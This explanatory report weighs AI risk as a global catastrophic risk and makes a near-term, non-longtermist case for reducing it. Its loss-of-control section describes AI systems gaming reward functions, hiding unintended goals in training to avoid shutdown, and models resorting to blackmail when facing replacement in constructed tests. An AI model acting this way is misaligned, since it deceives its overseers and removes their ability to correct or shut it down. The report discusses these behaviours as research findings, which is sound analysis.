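# AI risk as a global catastrophic risk, and the case for preventing it without appeal to the far future

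## The argument and the terms it uses

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does serious harm to people across the world. Authors set the threshold for such a catastrophe anywhere from millions to billions of deaths. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are the standard examples, and many researchers now add advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their main worry is that companies or governments will build AI systems more capable than people, fail to give the systems the intended goals, and then lose control of them. Researchers call a system without the intended goals unaligned or misaligned. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

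Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give two reasons why such an event would be very bad. It could kill billions of people. It could also finish off humanity or civilisation for good, and then an enormous number of people who might have lived happy lives never would. Longtermists, who hold that protecting future generations is a key moral priority, have often argued from those unlived lives. The near-term case rests on the deaths alone. It runs as follows:

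1. AI could kill a large share of the people now alive.
2. The chance of this within their lifetimes is not negligible.
3. People can reduce that chance at an acceptable cost.
4. So people who care only about themselves, their families or their contemporaries have reason to want it reduced.

Any of the premises could be wrong. Realistic AI disasters might kill thousands rather than billions, or might take power away from people but leave them alive. The next section covers that question and gives definitions of a global catastrophe. Whether the chance is negligible depends on forecasts and how far anyone should trust them, which the section after that discusses. The claim about cost needs the most work because it covers several different burdens. Governments would spend public money, and two later sections examine whether prevention is worth the price to citizens alive today and how much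 a society of purely selfish people would spend. Everybody would bear a second burden if caution delayed the medicines and wealth that AI might bring. The third falls on people who give their own savings or working lives. The conclusion is deliberately weak. It gives people a reason to want the risk reduced, but not yet a reason to give up their own money or time to reduce it.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post that sets the argument out in numbered steps, uses 1% as the threshold for a "not negligible" chance. The threshold applies to the chance that within a decade people develop technology that they cannot be confident humanity would survive, which is a milder outcome than catastrophe. A reader could accept that such a chance exists and still think survival very likely. The post concludes only that AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautionary measures,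 in a form still to be settled.

### "You and everyone you know"

Shulman and Thornley name two forerunners of the argument. The American judge Richard Posner wrote in 2004 about the costs and benefits of preventing catastrophes. Seth Baum (2015), in *The far future argument for confronting catastrophic threats to humanity*, observed that many people don't want to help the far future and looked for reasons that might still persuade them to act against such threats. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) gave the bluntest version of the argument in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*.

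Alexander was writing for effective altruists, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He had noticed that they increasingly presented their work as longtermism, with AI safety as a central example, and he thought this was a poor way to introduce it. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, where "transformative" means roughly that it changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Others expected it sooner. Alexander therefore told readers under about 50 that "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". His warning was about the readers themselves, not their children or their descendants in the year 30,000.

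Alexander contrasted this with the usual pitch, which began by asking people to give their descendants in the year 30,000 the same moral weight as themselves. He objected that, whether or not that claim is true, it is a slow way to alarm people about something that may kill them soon. He made the same point about pandemics and nuclear weapons, where longtermist funders typically support projects to prevent a disaster in the next 10 to 30 years.

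He saw further advantages in starting from the danger to the listener. Nobody has to accept a controversial philosophy first, and it is harder to accuse the speaker of neglecting people who are suffering now. People who object will argue, as they should, about whether there really is a high chance that everyone dies soon, instead of whether anyone can know how present actions will affect the year 30,000. He thought philosophers whose real motive is the far future should still say so. For everyone else, he thought the choice of framing makes little difference because the two outlooks rarely disagree in practice, a claim this report tests later.

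Alexander's argument has a gap. Cotra's dates are for the arrival of a technology. They explain the age of 50, since somebody who was 50 in 2022 would be 80 in 2052, but the chance of dying also depends on the chance that the AI is unaligned and the chance that it then kills nearly everyone. Alexander puts no number on either and says only "might". That is fair enough in a post about how to open a conversation, but it isn't enough to decide how much to spend.

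The philosopher William MacAskill, whose longtermism Alexander was partly criticising, replied beneath the post. He doubted that "existential risk" persuades people more easily, and called any agreement between the two outlooks fragile. But he accepted the core of the near-term case, writing that a sane world would be doing far better on global catastrophic risk even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

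### How the future comes to dominate

The argument that Alexander wanted to skip has a numerical half and a moral half. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give a short version. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, which is ten million centuries. Suppose that ten billion people live in each century, and that humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting the whole time. The expected number of future people (the number in each outcome, weighted by its probability) is then at least

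10,000,000 centuries × 10 billion people × 0.001 = 100 trillion people.

About eight billion people are alive today, so if the estimate of 100 trillion future people is right, they outnumber us by more than 10,000 to one. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, there would still be 100 billion future people. The estimate also excludes the settlement of other solar systems, which would make it much higher.

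The moral half is the claim that it does not matter when something happens. Greaves and colleagues think it clear that one should save two people from torture in a hundred years rather than one person in ten years, if there are no other consequences. Together, the two halves imply that a very small change in humanity's chance of survival outweighs almost anything else. To apply this to AI, they suppose that £1 billion of grants would cut the chance of a catastrophic AI outcome by 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. That would be worth a billion lives in expectation, so a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 people. By their figures, the best charities working on health in poor countries save about four people for the same money.

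Now suppose that the catastrophe would kill everyone, but count only the eight billion people alive today. The same cut in risk would save an expected 80,000 lives at £12,500 each, so the £10,000 donation would save 0.8 of a life, and the charity would save five times as many. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how £1 billion of grants changes the risk. Still, the near-term case has much less room for error. A longtermist can be wrong about the size of the cut by a factor of a thousand and still favour the grants, whereas someone who counts only the living needs the risk to be substantial and the remedy to be reasonably cheap.

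That room for error also worries Shulman and Thornley. They argue that if possible future lives count for so much, a government ought to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in existential risk, and no democratic government could sustain such a policy. Longtermists disagree about how much priority future generations should get. MacAskill distinguishes longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should be *a* key moral priority of our time, from strong longtermism, the view that they should be *the* key priority. He prefers to promote the weaker claim.

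### Ways of leaving the far future out

People who say they do not care about the far future may mean several things, and the strength of the near-term case depends on which they mean. The assumed reduction of 1 in 100,000 in the chance that everyone dies illustrates the differences.

A purely self-interested person counts only her own life, so for her the cut is a 1-in-100,000 reduction in her own chance of dying. That is worth having, and Shulman and Thornley say that even entirely self-interested Americans have reason to hope that their government does more. It does not follow that she should donate, because at the supposed price her £10,000 would lower her own risk by one part in ten billion. She should therefore want everybody to pay.

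People who care about their family or country count more lives than their own, and usually look further ahead. A child born this year may well be alive in 2100, so even a parent with no philosophical interest in posterity has a stake in the rest of the century. A patriot who counts the roughly 330 million Americans would value the same reduction in risk at 3,300 lives. Many people also care whether their nation will exist in 500 years, but the near-term case relies only on concern for people who are alive now or soon will be.

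A person-affecting view in ethics holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create happy people is no loss. Greaves and colleagues, adapting a slogan of the philosopher Jan Narveson, describe it as caring about making lives good but not about making good lives. The view is not selfish, because it counts all eight billion people alive today, including foreigners. The reduction in risk is therefore still worth the full 80,000 lives. The 100 trillion future people are not counted, because if humanity dies out there is nobody for whom their absence is bad.

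This is narrower than indifference to the far future, though. If humanity survives under bad conditions, those conditions will be bad for the people who live then. Greaves and colleagues therefore argue that even people with person-affecting views should be strong longtermists, because AI systems could gain great influence over human affairs and keep it indefinitely, so the values people give them matter for a very long time. Longtermists seem to have moved in this direction. Michelle Hutchinson's impression, in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), is that they now focus more than they used to on AI risks other than extinction. The near-term case does not cover a harm that begins in 300 years.

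Others accept that future people matter but doubt that anyone can do anything for them. One is the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2022), who wrote *Why I am not a longtermist*. He thinks people can estimate the probability of events decades away to within a factor of ten at best, so calculations with tiny probabilities are meaningless. He writes that what one expert had for breakfast would probably change the average of 1,000 experts' answers by more than 0.001%. He also objects that nobody can observe a probability falling. Efforts to prevent a catastrophe need a measurable target, such as carbon emissions or the number of nuclear warheads, and he expects progress against long-term dangers to come only through a series of short-term, measurable advances.

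Greaves and colleagues reply to part of this. They argue that extinction is permanent, unlike most effects of an action, which fade or scatter. They compare this to a golf ball that the wind blows about a green but that stays put once it drops into the hole. Anyone can therefore foresee that preventing extinction would change the far future, without forecasting what people will be doing in the year 30,000. This answers the worry about prediction better than the worry about measurement.

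Barak fully agrees that society should act on near-term risks, though he may disagree about particular numbers. He thinks most people would want to act if someone showed them a real chance of total destruction in the near future. In principle, he still counts all 80,000 lives. But his doubts also apply to the near-term case. The supposed cut of 0.001% is exactly the size of his breakfast effect, even when only living people count. It is also hard to name anything in AI that could be counted the way warheads can. Somebody who rejects longtermism for his reasons should want a good deal of evidence that people can reduce the risk, and should prefer versions of the argument with chances in whole percentage points.

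The remaining way to set the far future aside is to use a high discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later costs and benefits count for less than present ones. People in the far future are still counted, but costs and benefits to them get almost no weight. Discounting is part of cost-benefit analysis, the method governments use to compare a policy's costs and benefits in monetary terms.

### What a small cut in risk is worth

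Economists do not ask what a life is worth. They ask what people will pay to make their own death slightly less likely. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, explains the idea with an example. Take 100,000 people, and ask each of them what he or she would pay to lower the risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Suppose that the average answer is $100. If all of them get the reduction, one fewer of them should die that year, on average, and together they would have paid

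100,000 people × $100 = $10 million.

That sum is the value of a statistical life. It is called "statistical" because nobody knows whose death the group has prevented. The EPA stresses that the figure is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. Besides asking people what they would pay to reduce a risk, analysts look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets, and at the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation sets out a method for updating the figure every year in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The figure is now $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

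The value of a statistical life suits the near-term case well because it adds up what people would pay for their own safety. An official can use it without assuming that anyone cares about strangers or future generations. The EPA notes that people will often pay more when a measure also protects others, so a figure based only on their own safety may be too low. The measure also explains how £12,500 per life could look expensive to a donor comparing charities and very cheap to a government. At the EPA's illustrative $100 per person, 330 million Americans would together pay $33 billion for the hypothetical 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk.

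The method assigns the same value to a cut of 1 in 100,000 in everyone's risk whether it prevents 3,300 separate deaths or removes a 1-in-100,000 chance that all 330 million people die together. It counts only expected deaths, which are equal in the two cases. This deserves some suspicion. Many people feel that the death of everyone at once is worse than the same number of scattered deaths, and some of that feeling is concern for humanity's future, which the near-term case leaves out.

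The EPA's respondents buy safety for the coming year, but money spent on AI safety now may prevent deaths in ten or thirty years. To compare the two, analysts discount later benefits, multiplying a benefit that arrives in *t* years by 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, sets a standard rate of 3.5% in its *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026). This is made up of 0.5% for impatience, 1% for unpredictable catastrophic risks that appraisals normally leave out, and 2% because people will probably be richer later and an extra pound will then do them less good. HM Treasury uses 1.5% for effects on life and health, dropping the last part because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise. According to Shulman and Thornley, the White House office that reviews federal regulations tells agencies to run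 their analyses at both 3% and 7%.

Here is what a statistical life worth $10 million comes to today, at three constant rates, if the policy saves it later:

| Life saved in | At 1.5% | At 3.5% | At 7% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | $8.6 million | $7.1 million | $5.1 million |
| 30 years | $6.4 million | $3.6 million | $1.3 million |
| 100 years | $2.3 million | $320,000 | $12,000 |

Longtermists object to only part of the discount rate. Greaves and colleagues accept that a pound in ten years is worth less than a pound now, because people expect to be richer by then. They reject the half a percentage point in the British rate that gives joy and suffering less weight just because they come later.

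In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the UK Treasury, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom (2026) recommend a discount rate of 3% for ordinary projects but 1.5% for those that protect society against severe shocks. They argue that protective projects deliver their benefits when people are worst off and need them most. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism meant to avert the largest attacks. They do not mention AI, but work to prevent an AI catastrophe seems to be the same kind of project.

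The longtermist argument depends on future lives far outweighing present ones, and they do not if officials discount them at even a constant 1.5% a year. If 100 million people are born every year (ten billion a century) forever, with no chance of extinction, their discounted total is about 6.7 billion, less than the number of people alive today. At 3.5% it is 2.9 billion. A catastrophe ten years away keeps 86% of its weight at 1.5% and about half even at 7%, so the near-term case depends much more on the date of the danger than on the choice of rate.

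## Deciding whether AI risk is a global catastrophic risk

Whether AI risk is a global catastrophic risk depends on how bad an event has to be to count as a catastrophe. California's legislature set the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" from AI at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Shulman and Thornley reserve "global catastrophe" for events that kill at least 5 billion people. Other authors and governments have chosen numbers in between, and AI risk meets some of these thresholds much more easily than others.

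### Where researchers and governments draw the line

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), deliberately kept their definition of a global catastrophe loose. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage does not qualify. A pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion does, even if it spares an entire region. They left the cases in between undecided. *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum 2009) gives the upper figures as the threshold, which is more precise but slightly stricter than the editors' definition. COVID-19 was a global catastrophe by either definition, since the World Health Organization estimates that it led to about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021.

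The US Congress defined a global catastrophic risk without using numbers in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm human civilisation, or set it back, at the global scale. It defined existential risk more narrowly than most researchers do, as only the potential for human extinction. Both definitions are now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code.

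Forecasters define catastrophe with numbers so that someone can later check their predictions. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger describes a tournament that defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years. The tournament treated extinction separately, defining it as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, according to *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*

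Small differences in wording matter here. The forecasting site Metaculus asks whether the world's *population* will fall by 10% within five years, which is harder to satisfy. The population grows by roughly 70 million a year, so if births and ordinary deaths carried on as usual, the catastrophe would have to kill about

800 million + (5 × 70 million) = 1.15 billion people.

| Definition | Deaths needed at today's population | Other ways to qualify | Time limit |
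| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 (serious injuries also count) | More than $1 billion of property damage | A single incident |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million is clearly enough, 10,000 clearly too few | $10 trillion of damage | None |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | No number | Significant harm or setback to civilisation worldwide | None |
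| Forecasting tournament | 800 million | None | Five years |
| Shulman and Thornley | 5 billion | None | None |
| Existential risk, as most researchers use the term | None, if the loss is permanent | Permanent loss of most of humanity's potential | None |

The New York figure in the top row has changed since Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The Act's threshold for "critical harm" was then 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. In March 2026, Hochul signed an amendment that brought the Act closer to California's law, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the old article and adopts California's definition of catastrophic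 risk almost word for word, including the figure of 50. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a virtually identical definition in Illinois. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. California's has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The number of casualties is only part of the legal test. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) also requires the harm to come from a single incident in which an advanced model does one of several listed things. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The law excludes harm from information that people could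 easily find elsewhere and from lawful activity by the federal government. The definition can therefore exclude an enormous AI disaster while including a much smaller one.

A low threshold makes sense for a law that mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents, since a state would want to learn of problems long before millions of people were at risk. But this means that the word "catastrophic" in a statute is very little evidence that AI could kill a large share of the people now alive, which the near-term case needs to show.

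### Deliberate misuse

Biological weapons are the main worry here because they can spread by themselves. A bomb kills the people near it, whereas a contagious disease can kill people on other continents whom the attacker never tried to reach. For AI to contribute to such an attack, several things have to happen:

1. Somebody wants to cause mass death.
2. An AI system gives them expertise that they lack and could not easily get elsewhere.
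3. They obtain the materials and do the laboratory work successfully.
4. The resulting disease is both contagious and deadly.
5. Governments fail to contain it in time.

Without mentioning AI, Shulman and Thornley give some reason to take most of these steps seriously. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass casualties with biological agents, but a lack of technology and expertise held it back. Many countries ran bioweapons programmes in the twentieth century. Rabies and septicaemic plague kill nearly everyone who goes untreated, and COVID-19 reached almost every community on Earth. Shulman and Thornley see no strong reason why an engineered disease could not be as deadly as the first two and as contagious as COVID-19. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines do-it-yourself biology tools that let anybody with basic training in biology kill millions.

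Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears mainly on the second step. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with a basic technical background to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent. These precautions do not show that a novice with a chatbot can do what Aum Shinrikyo could not. The novice would still need materials and practical skill, and a weapon that works in a laboratory may spread badly outside it. But Aum Shinrikyo failed partly because it lacked expertise, which these models provide.

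Suppose a disease released in such an attack infected 80% of the world, or 6.4 billion people. It would kill 10 million if it were fatal in about 0.16% of cases, a tenth of humanity if it were fatal in 12.5%, and 5 billion if it were fatal in 78%. Even if it killed everyone it infected, 1.6 billion people would survive. These figures leave out vaccines and quarantine, which would reduce deaths, and the collapse of hospitals and food supplies, which would increase them. On these rough figures, an engineered pandemic could plausibly reach Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold without being unusually lethal, but would need to be both very contagious and very lethal to reach Shulman and Thornley's.

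### Loss of control

Shulman and Thornley describe how AI might cause a catastrophe even if no human wants one. Developers train an AI system with a reward function, a rule that scores its outputs, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to score better. It is very hard to write a rule that captures what people want. One program learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another learned to win a video game by reaching a coin that always lay at the far right of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, the program still got around the stage just as well, but it went right instead of going to the coin.

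So far, people have been able to shut such systems down or retrain them. But a much more capable system with an unintended goal might work out that it would achieve the goal less well if people switched it off or modified it. It would then have reason to behave well in training and hide the goal until AI systems together were strong enough to defeat any human response. Competition makes this more likely, since rival companies and countries may cut corners on safety. If developers disagree about how dangerous a system is, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to deploy it.

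The Tetris and coin programs are old and were harmless. In June 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional companies where the model had a goal to pursue or faced replacement. Some resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail. The researchers had designed the scenarios to leave the models few other options, so the results show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use. California and New York now require developers to report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is harmed. The requirement applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

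The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged in February 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Developers have released considerably stronger models since then.

People could lose control to AI systems without dying, however. Shulman and Thornley's sketch ends with AI systems defeating any human response, and those systems might then leave people alone. They might also kill people because people could build a rival or try to regain control, or because the systems used the land and energy that people need to live. The argument for mass death needs one of these reasons, plus some physical means, such as weapons, robots or people willing to carry out orders.

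If all of that happened, there is no obvious reason for the deaths to stop at a few hundred million. A capable adversary can look for survivors, whereas a disease runs out of people to infect. That may be why a researcher writing for the funder Open Philanthropy judged extinction to be much less likely than a lesser global catastrophe for every risk except possibly advanced AI. Loss of control could kill nobody, or enough people to meet any threshold in the table.

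### War

AI could also make a war between nuclear powers more likely or harder to stop. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. If AI helped one country track another's missile submarines, the second country might fear losing its deterrent and be tempted to fire first. The first country, knowing this, might be tempted to fire before that. Shulman and Thornley mention that most nuclear risk might come from new technology that casts doubt on second-strike capabilities, and Bostrom describes arms races in which whoever strikes first has a decisive advantage. AI might also speed up decisions until leaders have no time to check whether an alarm is false. A country might also attack a rival to stop it from building a powerful AI system first.

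The recent evidence for this route is weaker. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of nuclear powers in simulated crises, and in nearly all of the games at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon. This is a reason to keep such models away from launch decisions, but it is weak evidence about what governments would do, because no real cities were at risk in the games.

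The deaths are easier to estimate than the effect of AI. Most would come from famine, if smoke from burning cities cooled the climate for years and killed most crops. Shulman and Thornley cite the researcher Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would starve 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman thinks fewer warheads would be used and emergency measures would save more people, but he and Thornley still expect billions of deaths. Some scientists doubt that the climate would cool so severely. War could therefore reach the 5 billion threshold, but this is less certain than the average suggests.

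It is also unclear which deaths to attribute to AI. If AI provokes a nuclear war, an analyst could count the deaths under AI or under nuclear weapons, but not under both. Shulman and Thornley list the two risks separately and combine them, which is fine as long as no war is counted in both estimates. State law exempts lawful federal activity, so under its definition a lawful American military operation that used AI would pose no "catastrophic risk", however many people it killed.

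### Damage that builds up slowly

The remaining route is a gradual loss of human influence, without an attack or a rogue machine. Companies hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better, and their competitors have to follow. Governments do the same. Each step may be sensible, but people lose wages, skills and bargaining power. In the past, rulers have needed their citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which has given citizens some influence over them. If AI did most of this work, that influence might fade until people could no longer reverse the change. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

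The available evidence is about the beginning of the process, when people hand work over to AI. Legislators in California and New York thought developers' own use of their models important enough to require summaries of the catastrophic risks from it, normally every three months. Neither these requirements nor wide use by ordinary businesses shows that people will be unable to take decisions back. A firm can stop using a system that works badly, and voters can ask for limits, so anyone making the argument has to explain why these corrections would fail everywhere at once.

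Slow damage fits the definitions badly. It is not a single incident, so it falls outside the state laws. It might never kill anyone, let alone 10% of humanity within five years. Its losses could pass Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion mark if added up over decades, but so would those of many familiar problems. Its most lethal effect may be indirect, because a society that has lost the skill to run its own hospitals, farms or power grids would cope much worse with a pandemic or a war.

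### Globally catastrophic, existential, or both

Most existential risks, such as extinction, are also global catastrophic risks, and people often treat them as the worst of that category. Existential risks from AI are more likely than others to fall outside it.

An AI-aided pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe by every definition in the table except Shulman and Thornley's, but it would probably not be existential. Seven billion people would remain, about as many as were alive in 2011. Medieval Europe lost between a quarter and a half of its population to the Black Death without its civilisation collapsing. The writer at Open Philanthropy guessed that recovery from a global catastrophe is significantly more likely than not, but warned that there is hardly any precedent for one that kills a substantial part of the world's population. GiveWell (2015), the charity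 evaluator, similarly distinguished events that kill hundreds of millions of people from events that kill everyone.

Suppose that AI systems take permanent control of the world without hurting anybody. People live comfortably but can never again decide anything important. If this prevents humanity from becoming most of what it could have been, it is an existential catastrophe in the usual sense, even though nobody dies. Under the definition Congress adopted, it is not existential because humanity has not gone extinct, although it might well count as a setback to civilisation. A cost-benefit analysis that counts only lives saved would put the value of preventing it at zero. People alive today might still pay a good deal to avoid it, but the near-term case for prevention would have to rest on something other than their deaths.

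*Extinction of the human species* quotes a standard definition of existential risk, from Bostrom, which covers threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential. An AI system that killed every human and went on to flourish would itself be intelligent life from Earth. Under this definition, whether the killing counted as an existential catastrophe would depend on whether the future the AI built was desirable, though that would make no difference to the eight billion people it had killed.

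Researchers also disagree about when to judge whether a catastrophe is existential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks whether to define the term *ex post*, by how things actually turn out, or *ex ante*, by how the prospects look at the time. For example, a war might leave a few million survivors who have poor prospects but rebuild after 5,000 years. The war was not existential *ex post*, because humanity recovered, but it may have been *ex ante*, given the survivors' prospects the day after. The near-term case does not depend on this dispute, because the war's death toll is the same under both definitions.

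### How official bodies classify AI

The 2022 Act's examples of global catastrophic and existential threats are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from "emerging technologies". The Act does not name AI. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk.

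Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote that assessment at the research institute RAND, and they covered AI separately, alongside the hazards that Congress had named. They treated it largely as a factor that worsens other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, but acknowledged that it could also disrupt governments and economies or disempower people. The assessment is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the models that led developers to tighten their biological safeguards. The law requires a new one only every ten years, so the next is not due until 2033.

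The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more recent and covers only general-purpose AI. It sorts risks by how they arise: malicious use, such as help with biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of control; and systemic risks, such as damage to jobs and human autonomy. This classification helps policymakers identify sources of risk, but it does not separate risks that could kill 10 million people from those that could kill everyone, so nobody can cite it as proof that AI meets a particular threshold.

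California's legislators were also careful, writing that "there is concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks from malicious use and malfunctions, such as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Their definition of "catastrophic" has a threshold of just over 50 casualties.

### One disaster under every definition

Suppose a small group gets expert help from an AI model and releases an engineered virus. The virus kills 300 million people in two years and costs the world $30 trillion. Vaccines then bring it under control, and most countries recover within a generation.

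A disease that killed 300 million people before humanity recovered would plainly be a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's standard, with 30 times the deaths they considered sufficient. It also seems certain to satisfy Congress's wording, since it would be hard to deny that the disease had set civilisation back. It would not count as a catastrophe in the forecasting tournament, where the threshold is 10% of humanity, because 300 million is under 4%. Shulman and Thornley's definition would require nearly 17 times as many deaths. Nobody would call this extinction, and few would call it an existential catastrophe, since humanity recovered.

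Under the state laws, the danger was a "catastrophic risk" if it was foreseeable and the model's expert help contributed materially to the deaths, but not if the group could have found substantially the same information in a public library. This is the oddest result of all the definitions, because the exception would exclude 300 million deaths even though the category starts at 51.

The virus would kill 300 million of the 8 billion people alive today, so the average person's chance of dying in it is about 1 in 27, whether or not it meets any of the thresholds. The near-term case depends on how many people might die and how likely that is, so it does not strictly need AI to meet a threshold either. A label such as "global catastrophe" is a rough substitute for an estimate of the number of deaths.

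### Proving one threshold and using another

The usual mistake is to show that a risk meets a low threshold and then argue as if it met the highest one. For example, a writer may correctly point out that three states have legislated against catastrophic risks from AI, or that developers cannot rule out their AI models helping a would-be poisoner. A few paragraphs later, the same writer calculates expected deaths as if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people.

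The size of the error is easy to see if the probability stays the same. A 1% chance of an event at each threshold gives these expected deaths:

- 50 deaths: 0.5
- 10 million deaths: 100,000
- 800 million deaths: 8 million
- 5 billion deaths: 50 million

The probability will not really stay the same, because smaller disasters are usually more likely than larger ones. This makes the mistake worse, since someone who takes the probability from the first line and the deaths from the last is combining the probability of the most likely event with the death toll of the deadliest.

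There is a good case that AI risk is a global catastrophic risk in Bostrom and Ćirković's sense. An engineered disease could kill 10 million people without being extraordinarily lethal, and AI developers take seriously the possibility that their models could help to make one. Killing a tenth of humanity would take a much deadlier disease, a nuclear war or a loss of control over AI that turns violent. The case that AI could cause 5 billion deaths relies heavily on the last two, and the recent evidence for those comes mostly from simulations and constructed tests.

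Shulman and Thornley seem to make a subtler version of this mistake. They take the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the *existential* risk from AI and count all of it toward the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. But existential catastrophes include futures in which people survive and permanently lose control. If a third of Ord's estimate came from such futures, only two-thirds of it would count toward that risk. They also leave out AI disasters that could kill 5 billion people but still allow humanity to recover, which would raise the total.

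A sceptic may be right that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, but this doesn't show that there is no catastrophe to worry about. A disaster that killed nine in ten people would be nowhere near extinction, because 800 million would survive, but it would still kill 7.2 billion.

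## Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes

The chance of an AI catastrophe can't be estimated by counting past cases, as insurers do with house fires, because no AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe. Powerful AI is also too new for the absence of a catastrophe so far to be reassuring. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never happened, illustrates the problem. After *n* years without the event, the rule puts its chance in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2). Counting from 1956, when AI became a field of research, gives 1 in 72, while counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives 1 in 6. Neither estimate deserves much trust, because both depend almost entirely on the starting date.

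Researchers therefore fall back on judgement. They survey experts, run forecasting tournaments, or break the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities.

### What AI researchers say

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

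AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median estimate had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes from this spread that the field can't agree on anything.

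The mean of 18.3% is higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The mean is the right figure for readers who trust all the respondents equally, since picking one respondent's estimate at random would give 18.3% on average. The median is better if they suspect that the extreme answers are careless.

Neither figure represents the whole field. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues, and only 10% replied. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. Self-selection can have a large effect. For example, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% in answer to a similar question.

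Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. The researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, even though machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. A change of wording that can move a date by 56 years could easily move a risk estimate by several percentage points.

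People often misread these answers as the chance that AI kills everyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, cites a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years from the 2023 survey, but that version of the question also covered disempowerment. Like Toby Ord's estimate in the previous section, the figure includes futures in which people survive, so it overstates the chance of extinction by an unknown amount.

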